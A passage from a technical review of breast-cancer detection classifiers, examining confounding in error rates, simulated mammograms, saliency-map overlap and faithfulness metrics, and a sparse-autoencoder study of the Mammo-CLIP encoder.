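The classifier missed 19% of the patches with architectural distortion, against 7% of positive patches overall. The odds of a miss were 2.6 times as high with distortion (95% interval 1.8 to 3.6). The paper gives a risk ratio of 1.037, which can't be right when the miss rates differ this much. The standard conversion from the odds ratio gives about 2.3.

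Breast density mattered most for false alarms. The odds of a false alarm were 2.4 times as high in heterogeneously dense breasts, and 3.9 times as high in extremely dense ones, as in almost entirely fatty breasts. After adjustment, race and age had no clear effect on false alarms. Missed lesions did not differ significantly between Black and White women. Women in the "other" group had slightly fewer misses than White women, a borderline significant difference (*p* = 0.050).

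Woo and colleagues present the change from unadjusted to adjusted results as a sign of confounding, since many of the unadjusted differences were significant at *p* < 0.001. But they tested the unadjusted differences by treating 200 resamples of the same test set as independent observations. With enough resamples, that method makes even trivial differences significant, so some of these differences may not have been real.

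The matching by density was also incomplete. According to the paper's counts, only 19% of the test patches from almost entirely fatty breasts were positive, compared with 47% to 56% in the other three categories. If the training set was similar, the classifier could have learned to use fatty tissue as a shortcut for "normal". This can't fully explain the pattern of false alarms, because they also rose from about 6% in category B to 10% in category C, and those two categories had nearly equal shares of positive patches (47% and 51%). Dense tissue probably also looks more like a lesion.

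### Simulated breasts with known masses

In a simulation, researchers decide which breasts have a mass, so the label is correct by design. *Knowledge-based in silico models and dataset for the comparative evaluation of mammography* (Sizikova, Saharkhiz and colleagues, 2023) describes M-SYNTH, a simulated dataset built by researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration. It contains 1,200 digital breasts, 300 at each of four densities. Software compresses each breast and traces simulated X-rays through it to a detector modelled on a Siemens machine. Half of the breasts contain a single spiculated mass at a randomly chosen, anatomically plausible site. The dataset includes masses of different sizes and densities, and X-ray doses from 20% to 100% of the recommended level.

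Nothing else about the breast determines whether it gets a mass, so a classifier cannot use the hospital, scanner or patient group as a shortcut. Classifiers trained and tested on these images did better with larger and denser masses and mostly worse in dense breasts, while radiation dose made little difference. The denser breasts were also smaller, so the comparison between densities does not fully isolate the effect of density.

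Sizikova and colleagues also trained a classifier on 410 real mammograms from INbreast and tested it on the simulated ones. This classifier did worse overall but showed similar trends. The poorer results may reflect domain shift, because simulated mammograms don't look exactly like real ones. The simulated images also contain no microcalcifications, and each combination of settings had only 50 test images.

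A classifier that detects simulated masses could still rely on shortcuts in real exams, because the simulated images have no printed labels, biopsy clips or differences between hospitals unless researchers add them. The same software could image one digital breast with and without a mass, which would give an exactly matched pair without inpainting. The released dataset doesn't include such pairs, since the masses are in different breasts from the healthy images. If researchers made them and varied the detector settings separately, they could measure how much the mass and the settings each change a classifier's score.

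## Heat maps and their overlap with the lesion

A saliency map is a heat map that divides the credit for a classifier's score among all parts of the image, whereas an editing experiment tests only the region a researcher chose to edit. Developers often publish a saliency map with a bright patch over the tumour as evidence that the classifier uses the tumour to produce its score. That argument depends on two separate claims, that the patch falls on the lesion a radiologist outlined (region alignment) and that it marks what the classifier uses (faithfulness).

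### Three ways to make a saliency map

Grad-CAM, the most common method, starts from the network's last convolutional layer. By this stage the image has become a coarse grid of *n* cells, and each feature *k* has a value *F*ₖ(*u*) in each cell *u*. Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, set out the calculation. The first step is to find how much the log odds *z* of the score would change if feature *k* rose slightly in a cell, and to average this over the grid:

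αₖ = (1/*n*) Σᵤ ∂*z*/∂*F*ₖ(*u*)

The second step multiplies each feature by its weight, adds the features up in each cell and sets negative totals to zero:

*S*(*u*) = max(0, Σₖ αₖ *F*ₖ(*u*))

Software then enlarges the grid to the size of the image.

Many networks average each feature over the grid and then compute *z* = *w* · *h* + *b*. As Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, point out, the map then has an exact meaning. If *M*(*u*) = Σₖ *w*ₖ *F*ₖ(*u*) is the evidence in one cell, then

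*z* = *b* + (1/*n*) Σᵤ *M*(*u*)

and Grad-CAM displays the positive values of *M*. The map breaks the score down by location. It isn't an independent check on the score, because both come from the same features and weights.

Integrated Gradients gives a value to every pixel. It starts from a black image, brightens it in small steps until it becomes the mammogram, and records at each step how sensitive *z* is to each pixel. The credit for pixel *i* is

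(*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) × (average of ∂*z*/∂*x*ᵢ along the path)

where *x* is the mammogram and *x*′ the black image. In theory the credits add up to the difference in *z* between the two images. But a pixel that is black in the mammogram always gets zero credit, because *x*ᵢ = *x*′ᵢ. In the St. Louis data, where a missing view marker was itself a cue, this version of the method could never highlight the empty corner.

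Occlusion hides one small area at a time and records how far *z* falls. Jaheen (2026), in *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?*, blurred a 12.5 mm window, moving it across the breast in 6 mm steps. As with erasing a whole lesion, the score may not fall if other evidence remains.

### Overlap scores and chance

To compare a map with a radiologist's outline, researchers can choose a threshold and treat everything brighter as the marked region *A*. If *B* is the outlined lesion, two common scores are

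Dice = 2|*A* ∩ *B*| / (|*A*| + |*B*|) and intersection over union = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|

Intersection over union (IoU) and the Dice score both run from 0 to 1, and both penalise coarse maps heavily. The median lesion in Jaheen's data covers 1.3% of the breast. If the marked region covers 10% of the breast and includes the whole lesion, the IoU is 0.13 and the Dice score is 0.23. Marking the entire breast would give a Dice score of 0.03.

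The pointing game counts a hit if the brightest point of the map falls on the lesion, so it needs no threshold. Jaheen also accepted peaks within 5 mm of the outline, which makes chance hits more likely. For a round lesion covering 1.3% of a 180 cm² breast, this margin raises the chance that a random peak in the breast counts as a hit from 1.3% to about 3%.

Chance varies with the size of the lesion, and maps can also beat it without using the image. Jaheen cites work on coronary calcium in which a map of typical lesion locations outscored trained classifiers. Jaheen's second score, the energy lift, corrects for size. It compares the saliency per pixel inside the lesion with that in the rest of the breast:

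λ = log₂ [ (*E*/π) / ((1 − *E*)/(1 − π)) ]

Here *E* is the lesion's share of the saliency and π is its share of the breast area. Suppose a lesion covers 1.3% of the breast and holds 10% of the saliency. The lesion then has 0.10/0.013 = 7.7 times the average saliency per pixel, even though 90% of the saliency lies elsewhere. The rest of the breast has 0.90/0.987 = 0.91 times the average. The ratio of the two is 8.4, or about 3.1 bits. If the lesion covered 10% of the breast, the same 10% of the saliency would score 0 bits, the same as a uniform map.

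Jaheen mixes 1% of a uniform map into every heat map so that the score stays finite when the lesion gets no saliency. In the worked example, this changes the result by less than 0.02 bits.

### The best detector had the lowest overlap

In *Saliency of breast lesions in breast cancer detection using artificial intelligence*, Pertuz, Ortega and colleagues (2023) expected the saliency maps of good detectors to fall on the lesions. They collected mammograms from 191 women whose cancers the Finnish screening programme had found and from 191 healthy women, matched by age, screening year and mammography system. Two radiologists outlined the lesions in 370 images. Pertuz and colleagues then made Grad-CAM maps for four published systems and measured how much the maps overlapped with the outlined lesions.

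| System | AUC reported by its developers | AUC on the Finnish images (95% interval) | Median Dice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| End2End | 0.950 | 0.688 (0.655 to 0.719) | 0.042 |
| DMV-CNN | 0.886 | 0.571 (0.536 to 0.607) | 0.380 |
| GMIC | 0.930 | 0.571 (0.535 to 0.606) | 0.291 |
| GLAM | 0.882 | 0.528 (0.494 to 0.561) | 0.108 |

End2End had the highest AUC (0.694, according to the abstract) and the lowest overlap. If the lesions were about as large as Jaheen's, marking the whole breast would give a Dice score almost as high as End2End's. The true agreement may be even lower, because Pertuz and colleagues chose the threshold for each map that gave the most overlap with the outline.

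This single result does not establish a trend, though. Among the other three systems, GLAM had both the lowest AUC and the lowest overlap. All three performed so close to chance on these images that there was little successful detection for their maps to explain.

Pertuz and colleagues conclude that AI systems "do not rely on breast lesions as the main decision cue". This finding has at least three possible explanations for End2End. It may have used tissue texture that reflects a woman's risk, it may have used a shortcut, or its Grad-CAM map may not have marked what it used. The study design makes some shortcuts unlikely. Matching removed most of the information in age and machine type, and the researchers excluded women with earlier breast cancer or surgery, so scars and clips couldn't have helped much. But they didn't test whether the maps accurately showed what the systems used. Erasing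 the outlined lesions and scoring the images again would have shown directly how much End2End depended on them.

### Models built to localise

Pertuz and colleagues also asked whether interpretability makes detection worse, because GMIC and GLAM were designed to focus on small regions. *An interpretable classifier for high-resolution breast cancer screening images* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2020) describes how GMIC selects these regions. A small network scans the whole mammogram and produces a saliency map on a 46 by 30 grid. The model averages the highest values on the map to make a first prediction, so it can learn the map from image labels, without lesion outlines. It then cuts out the six most salient patches, examines them with a larger network and combines the results.

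On test images from New York, the GMIC model that localised best had a mean Dice score of 0.325 for malignant lesions and 0.240 for benign ones. Its AUC for cancer was 0.886, compared with an average of about 0.91 for Shen and colleagues' single GMIC models and 0.930 for their best ensemble, which had the advantage of averaging several models. Relative to the single models, better localisation lowered the AUC by perhaps 0.03, but this estimate is based on one model.

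The built-in map doesn't rule out a shortcut. GMIC's final step also receives a summary of features from the whole image, so information about the scanner could reach the score without passing through the six patches.

*Solving the Needle-in-a-Haystack Problem in Mammography Vision-Language Model with Differentiable Subset Sampling* (2026) presents TopKSigLIP, which learns from mammograms and their written reports. The model uses a low-resolution image to choose 15 of 256 overlapping patches, about 10% of the image, and computes its features from only those patches. About 4% of the training exams also had lesion boxes from radiologists. The paper compares TopKSigLIP with four other models on EMBED by fitting a simple cancer classifier to each model's features.

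| Model | AUC for cancer | Map peaks on the lesion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MedImageInsight | 0.850 | 12.7% |
| Mammo-CLIP (B2) | 0.836 | 11.6% |
| Mammo-CLIP (B5) | 0.850 | 11.3% |
| MaMA | 0.860 | 3.0% |
| TopKSigLIP (15 patches) | 0.855 | 42.1% |

MaMA repeats the Finnish pattern, with the highest AUC and the fewest hits. The paper conjectures that MaMA exploits shortcuts but doesn't test this. TopKSigLIP had 14 times as many hits as MaMA and almost the same AUC, which is evidence that a model can localise lesions better without detecting cancer much less accurately. The hit rates aren't strictly comparable, because the TopKSigLIP map shows how the model chose its patches and the other maps come from Grad-CAM. Even a patch centred on the lesion carries the scanner's contrast and grain, so a hit doesn't rule out a shortcut.

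### Are the maps worse in dense breasts?

Dense tissue can hide a tumour, so a heat map that fails more often in dense breasts would fail where radiologists most need help. Jaheen tested this on CBIS-DDSM, the US collection of scanned film mammograms, by training three network designs (ResNet-50, EfficientNet-B3 and ConvNeXt-T) on five splits of the patients, which gave 15 classifiers. The scores and maps for each mammogram came from classifiers that were not trained on that patient's images. The comparison covers 1,345 malignant views, 632 from dense breasts (the upper two density categories) and 713 from non-dense ones.

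Grad-CAM peaks hit 44% of the lesions in dense breasts and 58% in other breasts. Random peaks would have hit slightly more often in dense breasts, so the lower hit rate isn't due to those lesions being harder to hit by chance. Integrated Gradients and occlusion also did worse in dense breasts.

But the mix of cancers differed between the two groups. Calcifications made up 58.7% of the lesions in dense breasts and 31.8% in non-dense breasts. Calcifications also scored 1.81 bits lower than masses on the energy lift. Jaheen therefore fitted a regression that adjusts for lesion type, lesion size, breast size, view and several other factors, including a rough indicator of the scanner or site. The table gives each gap as dense minus non-dense, with 95% intervals in brackets.

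| Gap | Grad-CAM | Integrated Gradients | Occlusion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hits per 100 cancers, unadjusted | −14.1 (−19.3 to −9.2) | −10.4 (−14.9 to −5.9) | −12.7 (−17.4 to −8.1) |
| Hits per 100 cancers, adjusted | −7.6 (−12.4 to −2.0) | −3.7 (−8.5 to 1.3) | −6.8 (−11.3 to −1.9) |
| Energy lift in bits, unadjusted | −0.86 (−1.23 to −0.51) | −0.62 (−0.80 to −0.45) | −1.27 (−1.72 to −0.84) |
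| Energy lift, adjusted with shared effects | −0.15 (−0.53 to 0.23) | +0.10 (−0.14 to 0.35) | −0.56 (−1.00 to −0.12) |
| Energy lift, adjusted with separate effects | −0.17 (−0.57 to 0.23) | −0.19 (−0.39 to 0.02) | −0.24 (−0.71 to 0.23) |

The main analysis assumed that lesion type and the other factors affect all three methods equally. Case mix then explained 81% of the gap in energy lift for Grad-CAM, all of it for Integrated Gradients and 54% for occlusion. The remaining gap was statistically significant only for occlusion, where it was equivalent to a 32% lower ratio of lesion to background saliency. On the pointing game, case mix explained roughly half of each gap, and no remaining gap was significant after correction for multiple tests.

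The occlusion result is fragile. When the model assumed the same effects for every method, the adjustment moved every gap by the same amount, about 0.7 bits, so the method with the largest gap before adjustment also had the largest gap after it. When Jaheen let the effects differ between methods, all three gaps shrank to about −0.2 bits and none was significant. A statistical test clearly favoured this second model, although Jaheen had planned the first as the main analysis and labels the second exploratory. The occlusion gap also came largely from EfficientNet-B3, where it was −1.19 bits, compared with −0.07 for ResNet-50.

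Adjusting for lesion type may also remove part of the real effect of density. If dense tissue hides masses but leaves calcifications visible, density changes which cancers radiologists find and outline. When Jaheen adjusted only for factors that density can't influence in this way, the Grad-CAM gap was −0.51 bits (−0.90 to −0.12), much larger than the −0.15 after full adjustment. Which figure is better depends on how much density determines the mix of lesions in the dataset, which can't be determined from these data.

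### What the audit's controls add

A gap could come from the images, the classifiers or the saliency methods, and Jaheen used several controls to separate them. One control was a map made without a classifier, which highlights small spots brighter than their surroundings. It scored 0.44 bits lower in dense breasts, so lesions there do stand out less. The unadjusted gaps for the real saliency maps were larger, but after correction for multiple tests, only occlusion's gap was significantly larger than the control's.

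Another control replaced the trained weights with random ones, for Grad-CAM on all the classifiers and for Integrated Gradients on ResNet-50. The gap disappeared, so it depended on what the networks had learned.

Lesion reliance is the control that bears most directly on shortcuts. To measure it, Jaheen filled in the lesion and a 5 mm margin using the surrounding tissue, recorded how far the log odds fell, and subtracted the average fall after filling in up to five regions of the same shape elsewhere in the breast. This adds a healthy-tissue control to the lesion-erasing test. Lesion reliance was 0.34 lower in dense breasts, and 0.24 lower after adjustment (interval 0.02 to 0.46). The classifiers therefore seem to have relied less on the lesion in dense breasts, which partly explains the poorer heat maps.

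That doesn't mean the classifiers used a shortcut instead, because a partly hidden lesion provides less evidence. Their AUC was also lower in dense breasts, at 0.755 against 0.820.

The audit covers a single dataset of digitised film, and newer digital mammograms may give different results. Every image contains a lesion that a radiologist had found, and the classifiers only had to tell malignant from benign, so the study includes no normal exams and no cancers that dense tissue hid completely. Jaheen also scored the maps only inside the breast, so a classifier that used a printed label in the corner of the image could have passed.

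### Overlap without correct reasoning, and the reverse

A heat map can be brightest on the lesion even when most of the classifier's score comes from something else. Suppose a Grad-CAM grid has 100 cells. The lesion adds 1 unit of evidence in its own cell, and the scanner's contrast adds 0.03 units in every cell. The scanner then contributes 3 of the 4 units, but the lesion's cell is still the brightest. The map counts as a hit in the pointing game and has an energy lift of about 5.1 bits, far above that of the earlier worked example. Erasing the lesion would reveal the problem because three quarters of the evidence would remain.

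A heat map may also overlap poorly with the lesion even when the classifier uses valid evidence. Shen and colleagues show a cancer with widespread calcifications where the GMIC map marked only part of the outlined area, perhaps the most informative part. Evidence can also lie outside the outline, such as in the lines around a spiculated mass or in tissue that reflects long-term risk.

Researchers test faithfulness separately by changing pixels in order of their salience on the map. In a deletion test, they remove the most salient pixels first, and the classifier's score should fall quickly if the map is faithful. In an insertion test, they start from a blank or baseline image and restore the most salient pixels first, and the score should rise quickly.

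Akter and colleagues used these tests to see whether heat maps that overlap better with the lesion are also more faithful. They trained networks to sort 3,064 brain MRI images into three tumour types, with and without a method that rewards a network when the Grad-CAM map of a flipped or cropped image matches the flipped or cropped map of the original. The networks never received tumour outlines.

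| Measure | Ordinary training | Consistency training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Map peaks on the tumour | 27% | 36% |
| Share of saliency inside the tumour | 11% | 18% |
| Insertion score (higher is better) | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Deletion score (lower is better) | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| Region-removal score (higher is better) | 0.57 | 0.57 |

Overlap improved, but one faithfulness score got better, one got worse and one didn't change. The changes in faithfulness were no larger than the usual variation between splits of the data, and Akter and colleagues used one dataset and one network design. The results show that better overlap isn't enough to claim better faithfulness, but they don't prove that the two are unrelated.

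Faithfulness tests can also mislead, because their results can depend on how they remove parts of the image. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) showed this with a breast MRI classifier in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*. They removed patches either by painting them black or by blocking them inside the network, so that the classifier received no information from them. With black patches, the deletion score was 0.347 for Grad-CAM and 0.355 for a random order, which would suggest the map was almost worthless. With blocking, the scores were 0.336 and 0.512, and Grad-CAM looked clearly useful. As with black boxes in a mammogram, the black patches probably disrupt the classifier wherever they appear.

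In Poolpol and colleagues' malignant example, all the maps made for a specific diagnosis highlight the lesion, but the deletion scores of those methods across the test set ranged from 0.34 to 0.45 with blocking. A radiologist who looked only for a bright patch on the tumour couldn't have told the more faithful methods from the less faithful ones. This comparison is informal because Poolpol and colleagues judged the overlap by eye and averaged the deletion scores over scans with malignant, benign and no lesions.

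A good faithfulness score doesn't mean the classifier is using the right evidence. If a classifier depends on a printed label and the heat map marks that label, deleting the label will sharply lower the classifier's output, and the map will pass the faithfulness test.

### Can overlap still catch gross failures?

Overlap can be worth measuring even if it doesn't prove that a classifier reasons correctly. If a classifier relied on a view marker or a biopsy clip, its maps should often peak there, and a developer who checked a few hundred of them would notice. Low overlap can also justify a closer look, as in the brain MRI study, where the networks classified pituitary tumours with over 94% accuracy but fewer than 13% of the map peaks fell on the tumour. Earlier research had already shown that the type of tumour in this dataset can be predicted from parts of the images outside the tumour, though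 Akter and colleagues do not claim that their networks used those parts.

This defence holds for cues that occupy a small area, but not for a scanner's contrast or sharpness. These affect the whole breast and can leave the heat map's peak on the lesion, as in the 100-cell example. The developer also has to score the area outside the breast.

Maps could also be used to warn about individual patients, and Chapagai and colleagues tested this on chest X-rays. They trained two networks at one US hospital and tested them there, at a second US hospital and at two hospitals in Vietnam. For each finding a network reported, they measured how strongly the saliency was concentrated in the chest and checked whether this separated correct findings from false alarms.

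For the convolutional network, the heat maps had an AUC of 0.484 at the training hospital, 0.487 at the second US hospital and 0.618 in Vietnam. The network's confidence did better at the training hospital (0.646) and in Vietnam (0.685). Adding the maps to a detector based on confidence changed its AUC little, with the upper end of the confidence interval for the gain no higher than 0.011 at any site, and it made the detector worse in Vietnam. With confidence taken into account, more concentrated maps were associated with slightly more errors at the training hospital but fewer errors in Vietnam.

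These maps failed as a warning because false alarms also came from evidence inside the chest. The measure was coarse because it didn't test whether the saliency fell on a particular lesion, but a stricter measure would be hard to use in practice. A new patient's image has no lesion outline, and when the classifier raises a false alarm, there is no lesion to outline. Overlap is therefore better suited to auditing a classifier on a labelled test set than to checking its output for each woman.

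### How mammography papers evaluate their maps

Pesapane, Rotili and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Mammography*, found 14 studies published up to January 2026 that met their criteria. Five offered only examples for the reader to judge by eye. Seven measured the quality of their explanations on their own data, and two also did so on outside data. None tested whether the explanations helped radiologists.

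Of the studies in the review, the one by Cerekci and colleagues tested saliency maps most directly. It found pointing-game scores of 0.41 for Grad-CAM and 0.30 and 0.35 for two of its variants. The scores hardly changed when the researchers counted only cancers that the classifier had detected. Another study in the review reported scores of up to 0.64 with a different method and dataset, but scores from different datasets aren't comparable without chance levels and lesion sizes.

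The counts are a rough guide to practice, because the search found only 54 records and the final 14 studies don't include the one by Pertuz and colleagues. But papers outside the review show the same habits. *Proof of Concept for Mammography Classification with Enhanced Compactness and Separability Modules* (2025) describes heat maps that lie on the tumours in correctly classified images as "confirming that the model focused on relevant pathology", though it also acknowledges that Grad-CAM can't explain why a model makes a decision. *Explainable Breast Cancer Detection Using Hierarchical Multi-Scale and Edge-Aware Transformer Networks* validates its explanations through a qualitative reading of example maps from four public datasets. One of those datasets, CBIS-DDSM, includes the lesion outlines that Jaheen used to measure overlap.

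## Sparse features inside a mammography model: the Mammo-SAE study

A Grad-CAM map adds up all of a network's features in each cell, so it can't show whether the evidence in a bright cell comes from the tumour or from the scanner's contrast. To separate the two, *Mammo-SAE* (Nakka, 2025) splits the internal activations of a mammography model into thousands of simpler features. It then maps where the most active ones fire and measures how removing groups of them changes the AUC. The paper concludes that many features match findings that radiologists had outlined, and its results give some support for this. It also concludes that the model relies on confounding features in the background, but its results give very little support for that claim.

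### Why one unit responds to several things

A single unit in the network often responds to several unrelated things, which researchers call polysemanticity. This makes it hard to interpret the network by examining its units one by one. The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis, summarised in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025). Under this hypothesis, a network represents more features than it has units by giving each feature its own direction in the space of activations rather than its own unit.

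Suppose a network with only two units has to represent three things. A mass produces the activations (1, 0), a calcification produces (−0.5, 0.87) and a certain scanner's contrast produces (−0.5, −0.87). The first unit changes in all three cases and the second in two of them, so neither unit has a single meaning, but the pair of values still identifies which of the three is present.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites these activations as a longer list of latent features, most of which are zero. In this example it needs three latent features, one for each direction. Each feature multiplies the two activations by the corresponding numbers in its direction, adds the results and sets a negative total to zero. For the mass, the totals are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, so only the mass feature is nonzero.

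The method works less well when several things occur together. A mass and a calcification in the same place produce (0.5, 0.87), and the SAE turns on the two correct features at only half strength. The method therefore depends on each part of an image containing only a few of the things the network represents.

### What the autoencoder learns

In a real network nobody knows the directions in advance, so the SAE has to learn them. Nakka trained one to minimise

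*L* = ‖*W*(dec) φ(*W*(enc) *x*) − *x*‖² + λ ‖φ(*W*(enc) *x*)‖₁

Here *x* is the list of 2,048 activations from one cell of the network's final grid. The encoder matrix *W*(enc) turns it into 16,384 numbers, and φ sets the negative ones to zero. The result, *z* = φ(*W*(enc) *x*), is the list of latent features. The decoder matrix *W*(dec) is used to approximate *x* from *z*.

The first term of the loss is the squared error of this reconstruction. The second is the sum of the latent activations multiplied by a constant λ, which Nakka set to 0.00003. The SAE has eight times as many latent features as inputs, so it could reconstruct *x* in many ways, and the second term pushes training towards those with few and small activations.

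Neither term in the SAE's training loss involves masses, calcifications or cancer. The SAE learns whatever directions reconstruct the activations with few active features, and researchers have to work out afterwards what each one represents. Pach and colleagues (2025) found in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* that single SAE features were more consistent in meaning than the original units, which gives some reason to expect clearer meanings here too.

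Nakka's formula has no constant terms, although SAEs usually include them. For example, the SAE in *Automatic Image-Level Morphological Trait Annotation for Organismal Images* (2026) subtracts a learned constant vector before encoding and adds it back after decoding. Without such a vector, some latent features may have to be active in nearly every image just to reconstruct what all the images have in common.

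### The model and the mammograms

Nakka applied the SAE to Mammo-CLIP, the same mammogram encoder that Hajishafiezahramini and colleagues used in Newfoundland. Ghosh, Poynton and colleagues (2024) trained Mammo-CLIP on mammograms and radiology reports from the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center (UPMC). One network encodes the image and another the text, and training makes the two vectors similar when the image and report belong together. Training favors any feature that helps match an image to its report, so the encoder may also learn to represent implants, clips and breast density.

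The image network is EfficientNet-B5, a larger relative of the one Tsue and colleagues used. Ghosh and colleagues set pixels with brightness below 40 to zero and resized the images to 1,520 by 912 pixels. At that size, the final grid has about 48 by 29 cells, which gives roughly 1,400 lists of activations per image.

The mammograms for the SAE study came from VinDr-Mammo, which contains about 20,000 images of 5,000 patients. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) assembled the dataset with two hospitals in Hanoi and described it in *VinDr-Mammo*. Nakka studied two labels, the presence of a mass and of a suspicious calcification. Both labels record radiologists' findings, not proven cancers. According to the review *Neural Network-Based Mammography Analysis*, the radiologists marked only lesions above BI-RADS category 2.

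These labels limit what the study can show about cancer detection. Many masses are benign, so a model can use the right evidence for "mass" and still be a poor cancer detector. In the calcification task, a feature that fires on a malignant mass counts as misplaced, even though a cancer detector should use it.

For each finding, Nakka compared two versions of the classifier. The "pretrained" version keeps the Mammo-CLIP encoder frozen and trains only a linear layer on top, while the "finetuned" version trains the encoder and the linear layer together. Nakka trained a single SAE on activations from the fine-tuned calcification model and used it for all the other models.

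The frozen encoder may already have learned from VinDr-Mammo images. Ghosh and colleagues also trained a variant of Mammo-CLIP on that dataset by turning its labels into synthetic reports, and Nakka doesn't say which variant the study used. If it used this one, the frozen encoder had already been trained on VinDr-Mammo labels, so the study compared less training on those labels with more.

### Ranking, mapping and removing features

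The first step was to rank the latent features. For each class, Nakka averaged each feature over every cell of every training image, which gives the class mean

*m*ₜ(*c*) = average of *z*ₜ over all cells of all images in class *c*

where *t* is the feature and *c* is 1 for images with the finding and 0 for the rest. The features with the highest *m*ₜ(1) count as the ones most associated with the finding.

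This ranking favours features that are active over large areas, even if they are unrelated to the finding. Suppose a calcification feature has an activation of 6 in the 1% of cells that contain calcifications and 0 elsewhere, giving it a class mean of 0.06. If half the image is blank, a feature with an activation of 1 in every blank cell around the breast has a class mean of 0.50, so it ranks far higher. This second feature would have the same mean in images without calcifications, but the ranking doesn't compare the two means. Ranking by the difference *m*ₜ(1) − *m*ₜ(0) would avoid this problem.

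The scale of a feature's activations is also partly arbitrary. If a feature's activations halve and its decoder weights double, the reconstruction stays the same but the feature drops in the ranking. SAE software often prevents this by fixing the length of each feature's decoder weight vector, but the formula in the paper includes no such constraint.

In the second step, Nakka drew a heat map for each of the top 10 features and compared it with the radiologists' boxes. In the third, Nakka changed the latent features, decoded them and passed the result to the classifier. One version kept the top *k* features and set the rest to zero, and the other set the top *k* to zero and kept the rest.

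Each group in the third step combines the top *k* features for images with the finding and the top *k* for images without it, so with *k* = 10, a group can have from 10 to 20 features.

### Ten features and most of the AUC

Before removing anything, Nakka tested the classifiers on reconstructed activations. For masses, the AUC fell from 0.786 to 0.763 with the frozen encoder and from 0.856 to 0.855 with the fine-tuned one. For suspicious calcifications, the AUC after reconstruction was 0.933 with the frozen encoder and 0.979 with the fine-tuned one. The largest loss for masses was 0.023, or about 3% of the original AUC, although Nakka describes all the losses as less than 2%.

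The SAE's reconstruction could lose much of the information in the activations, including information about the scanner, and still leave the AUC nearly unchanged, because a linear classifier responds to only one direction in the 2,048-dimensional space. The share of the variation in the activations that the SAE reproduces is a more direct measure of what it preserves. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a share of 0.9978 for its own SAE, but Nakka doesn't report one.

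Keeping the top 10 features from each class nearly restored the original AUC in several of the four combinations of finding and model. When Nakka instead removed the top *k* features, the AUC fell sharply once *k* went above 10. Nakka takes this as evidence that the model depends on a small set of features aligned with the finding.

The results show that a small group of latent features carries most of the signal. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (2026) found something similar outside mammography, where 10 features recovered up to 87.8% of the performance of general medical image models. But a small group of features doesn't necessarily have clinical meaning. Because the classifier responds to a single direction, one latent feature pointing that way could carry the whole score. The signal could be just as compact if the fine-tuned model had learned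 to recognise a printed label.

Removing a group of features also can't show which of them mattered. Some of the top calcification features fire on the outlined region and others fire elsewhere. If removing them all at once lowers the AUC, the lesion features alone could be responsible. Nakka treats the result as evidence about the whole group, but makes the stronger claim in the paper's introduction that the group interventions reveal reliance on confounding features. Showing that reliance would require a separate test of the background features.

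A comparison group would also help. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026), a study of a chest X-ray model, disabled three components that appeared to respond to annotations printed on the images. This changed 10% of the 200 predictions, but the changes were at least as common for images without annotations as for those with them, so the effect wasn't specific to the annotations. Nakka could have run a similar check by removing random groups of features of the same size and average activation.

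### Overlap with the outlined findings

To measure overlap, Nakka kept the part of each feature's heat map above the 95th percentile, drew boxes around it and compared them with the radiologists' boxes. A box counted as correct if its intersection over union (IoU) with a radiologist's box was at least 0.25. The table gives the mean average precision (mAP) for each of the top 10 features, in order of rank, and the last row gives the arithmetic mean of the ten scores. mAP ranges from 0 to 1 and is high when most of the boxes are correct and most of the lesions have a correct box.

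| Rank of feature | Calcification, fine-tuned | Calcification, frozen | Mass, fine-tuned | Mass, frozen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.256 | 0.057 | 0.295 | 0.045 |
| 2 | 0.007 | 0.053 | 0.316 | 0.019 |
| 3 | 0.005 | 0.027 | 0.308 | 0.029 |
| 4 | 0.007 | 0.085 | 0.286 | 0.053 |
| 5 | 0.084 | 0.008 | 0.000 | 0.022 |
| 6 | 0.102 | 0.002 | 0.000 | 0.020 |
| 7 | 0.084 | 0.002 | 0.159 | 0.024 |
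| 8 | 0.083 | 0.011 | 0.000 | 0.022 |
| 9 | 0.166 | 0.033 | 0.182 | 0.018 |
| 10 | 0.278 | 0.053 | 0.135 | 0.025 |
| Average | 0.107 | 0.033 | 0.168 | 0.028 |

Nakka's description of the fine-tuned models doesn't match these numbers. Based on example heat maps, Nakka says 7 of the top 10 calcification features activate strongly inside the outlined region, while the mass features show "weak alignment". In the table, the top four mass features score from 0.286 to 0.316, higher than every calcification feature. Seven calcification features score above 0.08, but only two exceed 0.2.

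Nakka also links the lower AUC for masses to the supposedly weak alignment of the mass features. But in the table, overlap is better for masses, even though the model detects them less well. Pertuz and colleagues found a similar mismatch between accuracy and overlap in the Finnish study.

Masses may score higher partly because of their size. If the brightest 5% of the heat map forms a single compact area, the box around it covers at least 5% of the image. A lesion that covers 1% of the image and lies entirely inside that box has an IoU of at most 0.01/0.05 = 0.20, which counts as a miss. To reach 0.25, the lesion must cover at least 1.25% of the image, equivalent to a square with sides of about 132 pixels in a 1,520 by 912 pixel image. A feature could therefore fire exactly on a small cluster of calcifications and still score zero.

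That limit doesn't always apply. Ghosh and colleagues used the same percentile in their own localisation test but drew a separate box around each isolated bright region, and those boxes can be much smaller. Their method, which links image features to sentences in the reports, had an mAP of 0.45 for masses and 0.25 for calcifications. The size of the marked area also depends on how sparse the feature is. If a feature fires in only 2% of the image, the 95th percentile is zero and the area above zero covers just that 2%.

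The scores are hard to interpret because Nakka reports no chance level and no results by lesion size. A score of 0.08 could come from a feature that often finds calcifications or from one that fires on large areas that sometimes include them. The near-zero scores could come from background features or from accurate features for small lesions.

### What fine-tuning changed

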